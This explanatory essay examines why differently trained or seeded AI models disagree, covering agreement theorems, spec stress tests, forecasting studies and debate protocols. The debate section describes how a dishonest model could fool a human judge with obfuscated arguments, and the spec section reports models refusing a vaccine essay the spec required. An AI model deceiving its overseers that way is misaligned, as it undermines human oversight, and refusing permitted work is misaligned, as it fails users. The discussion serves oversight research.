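In *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* (2018), the AI researcher Abram Demski discusses a counterexample from Wei Dai. A programmer flips a coin to decide whether a robot will believe that coins land heads with probability 2/3 or 1/3. The robot is given 2/3 and knows that the flip decided this. To be pre-rational, it would have to believe that the programmer's coin was a guide to how other coins land. It has no reason to believe this, and it can keep its 2/3 belief without breaking any law of probability.

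It also has no reason to change, and neither does the company's first model. Calculated with that model's own probability of 0.8, its expected squared error is 0.16 if it keeps that number and 0.25 if it moves to 0.5. By its own estimate, moving would make it less accurate, even if it has a full account of where its prior came from.

Demski also questions the pre-prior itself. No actual agent has one, so it is unclear why a condition on an imaginary pre-agent should persuade a real agent to change its mind. He finds it less objectionable to treat the pre-prior as the agent's real beliefs about what would have happened if it had received another prior, but he thinks this raises difficult questions about counterfactuals. He still shares Hanson's intuition that something is wrong with the robot.

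In *Reflections on prerationality*, Wei Dai complains that Hanson's paper does not explain how an agent could become pre-rational. He offers a partial answer for cases like the robot's. The two possible robots are mirror images, so each can infer that if it moved to 0.5, the other would have done the same. No other number has this property. The answer depends on this symmetry, so it would not work for priors of 0.8 and 0.3. Hanson replied to Demski's post that a method for becoming fully rational from any starting point is too much to ask, and that he was only proposing one more constraint. Demski answered that Wei Dai was asking only for advice for a robot that is already rational in every other way.

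Demski suggests a possible form for such advice. Suppose cosmic rays occasionally alter a robot's stored probabilities. Its designer can program it to repair itself when it detects evidence of a hit, unless the damage is too great. A developer might similarly train a model to discount its own estimate when it receives a different estimate from an equally well-trained model with another seed. The correction would come from the design, and the model would not need a pre-prior.

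Wei Dai also argues that pre-rationality proves too much. If an agent must treat its prior as an accident of its creation, perhaps it must treat its preferences the same way, and then everyone should have the same preferences. Hanson answers that beliefs are about the world, whereas values are about the person who has them. This distinction seems reasonable, though Wei Dai suspects that the objective and subjective parts of a choice divide somewhere else. Code review involves both beliefs and values, because whether to block a change depends on the probability of a hole and on how much the company minds a delay. Hanson's argument gives two models a reason to agree on the probability, but they could still make different recommendations because their training gave them different attitudes to risk.

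The robot shows that a coherent agent need not be pre-rational, at least if coherence means only obeying the laws of probability. But the overseer can draw the conclusion about seeds whatever the models accept. Before training, the company is in roughly the position that Hanson had to imagine for his pre-agents. It knows that the seeds may lead to different priors, but not which model will get which prior. Unlike a pre-agent, the company exists and has real beliefs about this, and it has no reason to think that the seeds are connected to holes in its code.

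The company can also work out how much accuracy it would lose by trusting whichever estimate a random seed produced instead of averaging the two. If there is a hole, the estimates of 0.8 and 0.2 have squared errors of 0.04 and 0.64, which average 0.34. If there is no hole, the errors swap and their average is the same. Using the average estimate, 0.5, gives a squared error of 0.25 in both cases. That is 0.09 lower, so the company can prefer the average without a view on whether there is a hole.

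This also answers a commenter on Demski's post, who imagined people choosing each of their priors by rolling a die and dividing by ten. The average prior is 0.35, and the commenter saw no reason to think it better than a person's own prior. The average may well be worse on any single question, but over many questions, switching to it lowers the average squared error by about 0.03, whatever the answers are, because it removes the randomness of the die. Averaging over seeds likewise removes the randomness that seeds add to models, but it leaves any bias that all the seeds share.

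Two models that differ only in their random seeds may therefore keep disagreeing just because neither corrects for its seed's effect on its beliefs, which is a reasoning error rather than dishonesty.

### Almost common priors

Exactly equal priors are rare among agents in general, including models. Hellman and Samet prove in *How Common Are Common Priors?* that, for most ways of dividing information among agents, the sets of beliefs that could have come from a common prior are extremely sparse among all possible sets. If agreement theorems worked only for exactly equal priors, they would be of little use to an overseer with two different models.

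Hellman, in *Almost Common Priors*, shows that they still work approximately. His measure of how far agents are from having a common prior is called prior distance. It starts from the beliefs that the agents have now. For each agent i, let Pᵢ be the set of all priors that could have led to its present beliefs. For n agents, the prior distance is

δ = (1/n) × min Σᵢ Σ_ω |xᵢ(ω) − p(ω)|,

where the minimum is over every choice of one prior xᵢ from each agent's set and one distribution p that serves as a compromise. The distance is zero exactly when the agents could have had a common prior. Hellman proves that if two agents' posteriors for an event are common knowledge, they differ by at most δ. Aumann's theorem is the case where δ = 0.

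For example, the company's two models have no private information, so each has only one possible prior. Their priors over the states "hole" and "no hole" are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). The compromise (0.5, 0.5) differs from each by 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, and no other compromise gives a lower average, so δ = 0.6. The models' answers also differ by 0.6, the most the theorem allows. Nayebi uses the same distance without dividing by the number of agents.

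Hellman also describes the limit in terms of bets. Suppose the two models make an even bet of one dollar on whether there is a hole. The first bets that there is, the second bets that there isn't, and each expects to win 60 cents. In general, it cannot be common knowledge that every agent expects to gain more than δ times the largest amount at stake. If δ were below one billionth, two agents might have to risk billions of dollars before both could expect to win more than a few pennies.

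Different priors don't always lead to a lasting disagreement. In Hellman's example there are eight states. Player 1 starts with probability 1/9 for each of the first six and 1/6 for each of the last two. Player 2 starts with 1/16 for each of the first four and 3/16 for each of the last four. Player 1 then learns whether the state is in {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} or {7,8}, while player 2 learns whether it is in {1,2,3,4} or {5,6,7,8}. Each player now considers the states that remain possible equally likely, just as if both had started with 1/8 for every state. Their prior distance is zero, so they cannot agree to disagree about anything. Two models with very different training could be in the same position if their differences don't affect how they weigh the possibilities that remain after each sees its evidence.

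New information never increases the prior distance, and enough of it brings the distance to zero, provided that the agents begin by giving every state they can't rule out some probability. Suppose that n agents consider S states, and that their partitions have K cells in total at the start. Hellman proves that they could have had a common prior after at most

(n − 1)S − K + 1

steps, where each step lets at least one agent distinguish states that it could not tell apart before. For two models, two states and no initial information, the limit is a single step, in which either model learns whether there is a hole. For twenty yes-or-no facts it is about a million. The limit doesn't depend on how far apart the priors were, but the models do need new evidence.

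An overseer who knows the prior distance between two models can test whether different priors could explain a gap between their estimates. If the models settled at 0.75 and 0.35 and these numbers were common knowledge, their prior distance would have to be at least 0.40. If the overseer had good evidence that the distance was only 0.05, different priors could not fully explain the gap, and the overseer should look for unfinished exchange, faulty reasoning or a false report.

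## What do differently trained models disagree about?

An overseer seldom knows the distance between two models' priors, but can observe how often their answers differ and on what kinds of questions. The kind of question matters because Aumann's theorem applies to beliefs, not values. Two models may agree that a claim is probably false and still disagree about whether to help a user argue for it.

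### Twelve models and 300,000 dilemmas

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences using requests that force a model to choose between two things it is supposed to value. They started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had three models write a user request for each pair. The models also wrote versions in which the user clearly favors one of the two values. One user, for example, wants a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. This left more than 410,000 scenarios, about 300,000 of them clearly distinct.

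Twelve models responded to each request: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. For each of the two values, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible responses, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and the researchers used the scale to score every model's response automatically. The disagreement score for a request is

D = max(SD of the scores for value 1, SD of the scores for value 2),

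where SD is the standard deviation across models. If half the models score 1 and the other half 4, D is 1.5. The researchers used 1.5 as their threshold for high disagreement, because a score that high guarantees that at least two models are three or more points apart. At least one pair of models disagreed significantly in over 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged widely in over 70,000.

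Some of the differences were between companies. Claude models more often expressed "ethical responsibility", OpenAI models efficiency, and Gemini and Grok "emotional depth". Sampling noise could not produce this pattern across tens of thousands of responses. Biased labelling could contribute, since Claude 4 Opus, one of the twelve models, also identified the values in each response.

These patterns may also make models' priorities look firmer than they are. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values mattered more, and let them answer "depends" or "equal preference". The models chose one of those options in 48% to 100% of comparisons. A forced-choice test would have recorded a preference in each of those comparisons.

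### Does disagreement expose gaps in the rules?

OpenAI trains its models to follow its Model Spec, a public description of how they should behave. Zhang and colleagues gave the full April 2025 version to three judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and asked whether responses from the five OpenAI models complied with it. They flagged a response if most judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous. Each column below covers 1,000 scenarios.

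| Result for the five OpenAI models | Random scenarios | High disagreement among all twelve models | High disagreement among the OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| Some pass, some flagged | 22.8% | 57.1% | 77.0% |
| All flagged | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues infer that when models trained on one specification disagree, the specification probably has a gap or a contradiction. If the rules are clear and the responses vary widely, at least one response should comply, so if none does, perhaps none could. They found cases that fit this explanation. For example, the specification tells models to assume users have good intentions, but also to avoid giving out risky information. When a user asks for something with both research and harmful uses, a judge can fault one model for answering and another for refusing.

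The table gives this inference only limited support. In 77% of the scenarios where OpenAI's models disagreed most, the judges passed at least one response and flagged at least one other. Since an acceptable response was possible, the flagged responses could reflect a failure of training rather than wording. Unclear wording might have caused that failure by making the training inconsistent, but we cannot tell from compliance rates.

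The rise from 1.1% to 5.1% is also weaker evidence than it appears. Among scenarios where the judges flagged at least one model, they flagged all five in 4.6% of the random scenarios and 6.2% of the high-disagreement ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Disagreement therefore mostly identifies requests where some model is likely to fail, rather than requests where every model must fail.

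A gap in the specification better explains the cases where all five models passed despite disagreeing. In one such case, a user in danger asked how to build weapons for self-defence. All the models refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The specification allowed both kinds of response and gave no reason to prefer the more helpful one.

Other disagreements had causes outside the text. Claude 4 Opus refused a request for a synthetic biology study plan because Anthropic had added a separate safety filter to that model. Models can also agree with each other and still violate their specification. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the specification required them to present views from across the spectrum of opinion.

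The judges are another source of uncertainty. Their agreement on 5,000 responses had a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% of the responses, and the other two judges flagged about 36% each. In one case, a parent asked for a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change. o3 passed the response because it contained no false science, while Claude 4 Sonnet objected that leaving out established theories made it inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues attribute most such disagreements to the wording of the specification.

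Some of the disagreement may come from the judges, because models also disagree when they apply more specific rules. In *ComplexIF* (2026), three judges checked whether responses followed particular instructions, and each pair's kappa was between 0.53 and 0.64. The voting rule also affects the results. In the stress test's highest band of disagreement, the judges flagged all five models in 9.7% of scenarios by majority vote, but in 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough.

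A better test would be to rewrite a disputed passage, retrain the models, and see whether they still disagree. OpenAI has since rewritten much of the text, but this doesn't provide the test, for two reasons. OpenAI changed many passages at once, and it said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the changes, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), which cites Reuters. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, reorganised the guidance around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. The new version also updates the rules for resolving conflicts between instructions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in substance. Mowshowitz also complains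 that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little help with difficult cases.

### Splits over facts

The studies of factual questions below measure only the models' initial disagreement. They don't measure how much of it would persist, because the models had no chance to revise their answers after seeing each other's.

Models with similar exam scores often get different questions right. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) compared models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects and to 448 expert-level science questions. Any two models that scored above 60% gave different answers to 16% to 38% of the first set and 17% to 32% of the second. The prompts were identical and the temperature was 0, so little of this disagreement is sampling noise. But the answers came from earlier benchmark releases, so the rates are for older models.

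Newer models given identical evidence contradicted each other less often. *Re-Search* (2026) gave three open models the same research paper and summary of its solution, then asked them 9,774 questions to answer with yes, no or unknown. Any two of them gave opposite answers to only 6.5% to 10.8% of the questions. Most of their disagreements were over whether to answer "unknown", which one model did 24% of the time and another 6%. Models with the same beliefs could still split in this way. If two models both assign yes a 70% probability, one could answer "yes" while the other, which requires more certainty, answers "unknown".

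Models have more room to differ on claims that people want checked, because they may find different evidence. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined posts that users had asked xAI's Grok to verify. When a second system, Perplexity, could reach a verdict, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. *Beyond Benchmarks*, a July 2026 study by the fact-checking company Lenz, covers newer models but is weaker evidence because it has no human-checked answers. Five models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, rated 997 claims on a five-point scale from true to false. They were unanimous on 37% of the claims. At least two models were two or more points apart on 23%, but one answered "true" and another "false" on only 3%. Each model did its own web search, so the study cannot show whether the models disagreed because of different priors or different information.

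Forecasts avoid the problem of models having seen the answers in training. The cleanest comparison of priors is *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at the forecasting company Mantic gave five models the same evidence, collected in advance, and took three forecasts from each on 113 questions about world events. GPT-5's and Kimi K2.5's forecasts were close to Gemini 3 Pro's, while Grok 4's differed more. Grok was only third in accuracy but the hardest to replace in a team. The best team without it scored about 1.7 points lower, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points. Grok's errors were apparently different enough to cancel some of the others'. With so few questions and no margins of error, the ranking is more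 reliable than the exact figures.

Averaging only three forecasts leaves some noise, and noise can be larger than the difference between two companies' models. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compared responses to 90 documents on a single scale of agreement. GPT-5.4 scored 0.272 against a second response of its own and 0.203 against Claude Opus 5. The gap of 0.069 is the disagreement that sampling noise does not explain. The older GPT-4o scored only 0.101 against itself, so two of its responses to the same prompt were less alike than a response from GPT-5.4 and one from Claude Opus 5.

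### Ambiguous questions or different models?

Two models may disagree because the question is unclear or because their training taught them to read it differently. Evidence for the first explanation comes from *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), in which 13 models sorted texts using the same categories as human coders. The models disagreed with each other much more about texts the human coders had disagreed about. In the studies with more reliable human coding, the models' agreement with a human coder fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones.

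*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) reports contrary evidence. Seven models scored company calls on 13 measures, and the calls they disagreed about most were not followed by more disagreement among financial analysts or by heavier trading. This suggests that much of the variation came from the models. However, analyst disagreement and trading are a less direct test of ambiguity, because analysts and traders respond to much more than the wording of a call.

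Training seems to affect disagreement more than instructions to play a role do. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) first tried telling models to imitate particular experts, using samples of the experts' writing, but the answers hardly varied. Models from different companies gave much more varied answers than models from the same company. Forecasting errors show a similar pattern. For events after the models' training, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.75 between the errors of two Claude models and 0.53 between those of a Claude and a Qwen model.

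### Runs that differ only in their seed

Models from different companies differ in data, design and instructions at once. *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) isolates the effect of the random seed by training pairs of image classifiers on the same data with different seeds.

The share of new images on which two such networks disagreed was close to the share that one of them got wrong, so many of their mistakes were different. The error rate was between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate, even for networks that had trained on only 2,000 images and got more than half of the new ones wrong. Someone could therefore estimate a network's error rate from how often it disagrees with another, without knowing any of the right answers.

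Jiang and colleagues proved that the two rates are equal on average if the runs are calibrated as a group. Suppose that 80% of runs label a certain kind of image "cat" and 20% label it "dog". Calibration means that 80% of these images really are cats. Two randomly chosen runs disagree with probability

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

A single run is wrong if it answers "dog" for a cat or "cat" for a dog, which also has probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. With more than two labels, both rates equal the average of 1 − Σ q_k² over all images, where q_k is the share of runs that choose label k.

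This equality can fail for language models. The same calculation applies to repeated answers from one model, because the randomness can come from sampling as well as from training. In Ding's study, GPT-4.1's most common answer to a science question made up 89% of its 50 answers on average. Two of its answers to the same question would therefore differ at most about 21% of the time (1 − 0.89²), but its most common answer was wrong 52% of the time, so disagreement would have greatly underestimated its error rate. When GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller model, wrote out its reasoning, its average gap between agreement and accuracy fell from 0.30 to 0.22.

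Answers might vary more between models trained with different seeds than between repeated samples from one model. But if the models learn the same misconceptions from their shared training text, they too will disagree less often than they are wrong.

Whether or not two models are calibrated, at least one is wrong whenever they give different answers to a question with one right answer, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. If the software company's two models give opposite verdicts on 10% of code changes, they are wrong at least 5% of the time on average. They could be wrong much more often if they share errors, and *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) points out that methods that estimate error from agreement fail in that case.

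## Can limited reasoning keep honest models apart?

When two models give opposite answers, one may be wrong because it has not thought the problem through, like a code reviewer that stops tracing the payment data too early. Perfect Bayesians never disagree for this reason, because they see every consequence of their evidence at once. In *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?*, Hanson (2003) examined whether limited reasoning can explain lasting disagreement between honest agents.

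### Bayesian wannabes

A Bayesian wannabe tries to make the estimates a perfect Bayesian would make from the same evidence, but makes errors in computing them. Hanson developed the idea in his 1998 doctoral thesis, *Four Puzzles in Information and Politics*. If a Bayesian with agent A's evidence would estimate a quantity at X, agent A's estimate is X + e. The error e can be any size and can vary in any way from state to state.

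An agent's average error is the mean of e over a set of states, weighted by the common prior. Hanson calls it state-independent because it is the same whichever state is true. The value of π is also state-independent. In an example from the thesis, two agents agree on a gold coin's dimensions and on the price of gold, but value the coin differently because they use different approximations of π. They could not learn which approximation is better by observing the coin.

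The theorem requires each agent to believe that its own average error is about zero, since an agent that thought its estimates were 0.1 too high on average could improve them by subtracting 0.1. The agents must also understand how a lasting disagreement is connected to their average errors.

This connection comes from Aumann's proof. Let C again be the set of states that the walk can reach from the true state, and suppose that A's estimate is at least d higher than B's everywhere in C. Without errors, each agent's estimates would average out over C to the same overall figure, as the classes and the sports teams did in the school. The whole gap must therefore come from the errors:

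average error of A − average error of B ≥ d.

A believes its own average error is zero, so it must believe B's is −d or lower. But B believes its own average error is zero, so the two disagree by at least d about B's average error. By the same reasoning, they disagree by at least d about A's. Hanson also proves a version for agents who are only fairly sure of each other's opinions.

If the code reviewers' final answers of 0.75 and 0.35 are common knowledge, A must think that B's estimates are 0.40 too low on average in such situations, while B thinks its own estimates are right on average. They therefore disagree about who reasons better as well as about the code. A bug report that only A has seen cannot justify this disagreement, because B's average error is taken over both the states in which A has such a report and those in which it doesn't.

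The theorem lets the company replace a question about one code change with a question it can investigate by comparing each reviewer's past estimates with what happened. It does not prove that honest agents must agree. Hanson assumes a common prior throughout, and he leaves open whether agents can rationally keep disagreeing about a computation.

People often seem to doubt each other's reasoning without good grounds. In an experiment reported in *Diverging Opinions* (Andreoni and Mylovanov, 2012), participants kept disagreeing even when everyone knew about the disagreement. They made full use of information they received directly, but discounted it when they had to infer it from other people's actions. Cowen and Hanson cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague.

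A copy of a model has less justification for this attitude, because the other copy has the same weights. One copy may have reasoned further on a particular occasion, but both can take that into account if they can read both transcripts. Cowen and Hanson argue that a truth-seeker who doesn't know which line of thought is most reliable should average over many. By this argument, a copy should give another copy's reasoning the same weight as its own unless the transcripts show a reason not to.

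### Predicting the next disagreement

Aumann's theorem applies once opinions are common knowledge, which may take many rounds. Hanson (2002), in *Disagreement is unpredictable*, proved that if two Bayesians share a common prior, neither can publicly predict whether the other's later estimate will be higher or lower than its own present one. This holds at any point in a conversation, even if new private information keeps arriving.

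Let X be A's present estimate of some quantity, Y B's later estimate, and Z A's expectation of Y. All three have the same average over the states in C as the quantity itself, so Z − X averages zero. If it is common knowledge that Z is never below X, no negative differences can cancel positive ones, so Z must equal X.

The prediction has to be public. A may privately expect B to answer 0.3 because B hasn't seen the bug report. But if A announces that its own estimate is 0.8 and that it expects B's to be lower, B learns that A has evidence for a higher estimate. A Bayesian B would then revise its estimate until A could no longer predict, on average, whether B's estimate would be above or below 0.8.

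The company can test its reviewers for this. Suppose it collects 200 code changes for which A estimates 0.5 and predicts that B will answer 0.7, and B sees both numbers before it answers. B's answers do average 0.7. If they have a standard deviation of 0.2, chance would rarely move their average by more than 0.03, so the gap of 0.2 is real. Unless the models have different priors, at least one of them is wasting information, and the outcomes show which:

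| Changes that have a hole | Model that could have done better | Avoidable squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | A, by adopting its own forecast of B | 0.04 |
| 50% | B, by giving A's estimate more weight | 0.04 |
| 60% | Both, by moving towards each other | 0.01 each |

The test has to use the average difference between A's and B's answers, because looking only at whether B's answer is higher or lower can mislead. If A says 0.5, a perfectly rational B could answer 0.55 nine times out of ten and 0.05 the tenth time. A could predict "higher" and be right 90% of the time, even though B's answers average exactly 0.5.

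### Do language models update coherently?

A Bayesian can't predict the direction of its own next change of mind either. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used this to test models as they reasoned. They had six models from 2024 and 2025 write out their reasoning about future events, opinions from an online debating forum, and whether a conference had accepted a paper. GPT-4o read each step and rated how strongly the model believed the claim, from 0 to 1. The researchers then fitted the line

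change in belief = constant + M × starting belief.

For a Bayesian, M should be zero. A positive M means that the more a model believes a claim at the start, the more its belief tends to rise, a pattern He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and type of question. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for conference papers and 0.103 for forum opinions. Asking the models to think critically made little difference overall. On forecasting questions, predictions tended to be less accurate when M was further from zero.

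Random mistakes in GPT-4o's ratings are unlikely to explain these results. If GPT-4o happens to rate a starting belief too high, its next rating will tend to be lower, which pushes M below zero. M could also be positive because models begin too cautiously and then rightly become more confident, but then we would expect entrenchment to go with better forecasts, not worse ones.

Entrenchment could widen disagreement between copies. Suppose that random sampling gives one copy an initial belief of 0.6 and another 0.4, and that M is 0.1 at every step. The gap then grows by a tenth per step, from 0.20 to about 0.32 after five steps. This is an extrapolation, because He and colleagues compared beliefs across questions and did not measure the gap between two copies answering the same question.

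Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a more temporary kind of incoherence in *From Drift to Coherence*. They had a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row while showing it its earlier answers. Those answers contain no new evidence, so the model's average probabilities for the options should have stayed the same. Instead they drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list with five answers from separate runs removed most of the drift. A copy that has just received a question may therefore give different probabilities from one that has already answered it several times, even though both have the same evidence.

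Models follow Bayes' rule only roughly when they update on new evidence. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that, among models trained only to predict text, larger and more capable ones followed the rule more closely. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports that models approximated Bayes' rule in mock trials but departed from it in predictable ways, even when instructed to follow it.

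*AutoDiscovery* (2025) describes a model that gave new evidence too much weight. The model started with a strong prior belief in a hypothesis, then received 25 facts supporting it and 25 contradicting it. Its probability for the hypothesis fell to 0.51, as if it had no prior, while an explicit Bayesian calculation gave 0.74. Similarly, *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found no entrenchment when models searched for good chemical recipes. The first batch of results seems to have overwritten most of their earlier beliefs.

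These findings are compatible with entrenchment, because He and colleagues studied models reasoning without outside evidence, whereas the chemistry models received fresh data. If the code reviewers each reacted too strongly to the other's report, they might swap their estimates of 0.8 and 0.3. Moving by only 0.05 each looks more like reacting too little, though Bayesians can also move that little in a single exchange.

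The order in which a model reads evidence can also affect its conclusion. A Bayesian who reads two independent reports reaches the same conclusion whichever comes first, but in earlier studies cited by He and colleagues, rearranging the examples in a prompt changed a model's answers. Two copies could therefore disagree because one read the bug report before the test results and the other read it after. The company can check for this by giving each copy the files in both orders.

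### Arguments too large to check

Sometimes no realistic amount of reasoning would settle a dispute. Suppose A writes a 100-step argument that a code change is safe, and neither reviewer can find a mistake in it. A thinks each step has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, while B thinks the chance is 1%. If mistakes are independent, A should be about 90% confident that every step is sound, and B only about 37%. They have read the same argument, and their dispute is about A's error rate, as Hanson's theorem would lead us to expect. The company could test this by checking 1,000 steps from A's earlier arguments. A would expect about one mistake and B about ten.

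A dishonest model can exploit arguments of this size. In AI debate, a proposed method for supervising models, two models argue before a human judge and break a hard question into parts until one is small enough for the judge to check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from code review. One model says a function is wrong, and the dispute narrows until it depends on which version of a library the company uses. The judge can look this up without understanding the rest of the code.

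This fails if a dishonest debater divides an easy question into parts that neither side can check, which researchers call the obfuscated-arguments problem. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The debater splits the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Both debaters can quickly test the number and learn that it is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal a factor, and finding one could take far more computing power than they have. The honest debater knows that one of the claims is false but can't tell which.

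A judge who can't run the test sees one model present a detailed argument and another insist, without pointing to a flaw, that it must be wrong. The judge could see the same exchange if the argument were correct and the critic mistaken, so the critic's failure to locate the flaw is poor evidence that it is dishonest or incompetent.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a debate in which the critic doesn't have to find the flaw. One model, the prover, divides its claim into subclaims, and the critic, called the estimator, assigns them probabilities. The prover then chooses a subclaim to examine and says whether its probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller subclaims until a human judges the last one. In each round, the prover gains if the estimator's new probabilities imply a change in the direction the prover predicted, and loses if they imply the opposite. So the estimator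 loses if the prover can predict how its estimates will move. Hanson showed that this kind of predictability is impossible between Bayesians.

If one of ten subclaims is false and neither model can identify it, the estimator can give each a 10% chance of being the only false one. The prover will probably choose a true subclaim, for which the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover does the same in the next round, the error falls to about 1 point, so the prover gains very little by hiding the flaw.

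An honest prover is guaranteed to be able to win only if it can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. Formally, if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. A small ρ means a stable argument. If two thirds of studies support a drug, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. For an argument that needs all 100 of its steps, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error at each step could make it certain that one of them is wrong.

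The method may therefore reject a correct argument that is too fragile. For code, the prover might do better to supply many overlapping tests than one long chain of reasoning. For mathematical subclaims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest proofs that a computer can check.

The protection against a dishonest prover holds without stability, but the estimator must do more computation than the prover. The bound on this extra computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so each round can have only a few subclaims. The guarantee also applies to the average over many questions, not to each debate.

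The current version of the proof, from July 2026, corrects an error in an earlier definition of stability. It shows that a good enough estimator exists, but constructs one using the correct answers, which a real estimator would not have. Training would have to find such an estimator another way, and whether it can do so with language models is still open.

### Does more reasoning time bring models together?

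There is little direct evidence on whether longer reasoning reduces disagreement. For copies, the best indication is Althoubi's experiment with the Qwen3 models, in which written reasoning made errors rarer and the remaining wrong answers more alike. Both changes would tend to make copies agree more often, though sometimes on the same mistake.

Longer exchanges may make models' belief updates less Bayesian. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) tested models in games where they had to keep revising their beliefs about hidden information. Their updates were roughly Bayesian at first but became less so as play continued. In the early rounds, beliefs decoded from the models' internal activity followed Bayes' rule more closely than the beliefs the models stated. Some of the incoherence may therefore arise when a model puts its belief into words, and more reasoning would not necessarily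 correct that.

Results from He et al. also suggest that extra reasoning can strengthen a model's initial view instead of testing it. He et al. did not systematically study models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, which have since become common, so newer models may behave differently.

The company could measure the effect on its own reviewers by giving both the same files and varying how long they may reason. At each length, it would average many answers from each reviewer and compare the averages with each other and with the known outcomes of past reviews. If longer reasoning narrows the gap between the reviewers and improves accuracy, unfinished reasoning probably contributed to the disagreement. If it narrows the gap without improving accuracy, the reviewers may only be converging on a shared mistake.

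## What happens when models discuss their disagreements?

The software company can let the code reviewers read each other's answers and revise their own, instead of giving each more time to reason alone. If both have read the same files, neither has evidence the other lacks, though one may notice a mistake in the other's reasoning. If they have read different files, a discussion could combine what they know, as conversations do in Aumann's theory.

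### Debate between copies with the same information

Most experiments have given every model the same question and the same information. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard method, multi-agent debate. Several copies of a model answer a question separately. Each then reads the others' answers and reasoning and writes a new answer, and they repeat this for a fixed number of rounds. Most of the paper's experiments used three copies and two rounds. Du and colleagues reported that debate improved GPT-3.5's arithmetic, its reasoning and the accuracy of its short biographies. The copies nearly always ended with the same answer, and the researchers described them as "agreeable".

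A debate collects several answers as well as discussing them, and several answers can raise accuracy without any discussion, as majority voting does. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, measured the two effects separately. Five copies of a small model answered questions from seven benchmarks, which covered arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, two kinds of common sense, and judgements of which reply people would prefer. The researchers compared a vote on the copies' first answers with a vote taken after debate:

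| Average accuracy on seven benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Much of the gap for Qwen comes from arithmetic, where the vote without debate was right 99% of the time and the vote after five rounds 67%. On the other six benchmarks, voting without debate and voting after two rounds both scored about 73%. For Llama, voting without debate still led by about 2.5 points with arithmetic excluded.

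Larger models gave similar results. With a Qwen model of 32 billion parameters, voting scored 94.3% on school mathematics without debate and 94.0% after two rounds of debate. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) reports much the same for models of this size on medical questions. Giving the copies different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, helped debate beat voting on medical questions (84.2% to 82.4%), but a similar team did much worse than voting on school mathematics.

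### Debate as drawing balls from an urn

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a mathematical model of debate. Each agent's belief is a list of positive numbers, one for each possible answer, like the numbers of balls of each colour in an urn. To answer, the agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, whose average is each colour's share of the balls, then draws an answer using those probabilities. Its overall chance of giving an answer therefore equals that answer's share of the balls.

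After each round, the agent adds one ball for every answer it has read, including its own. If the urn held α₁ balls for the correct answer out of α in total, and c₁ of the c answers were correct, its new belief in the correct answer is

p = (α₁ + c₁) / (α + c).

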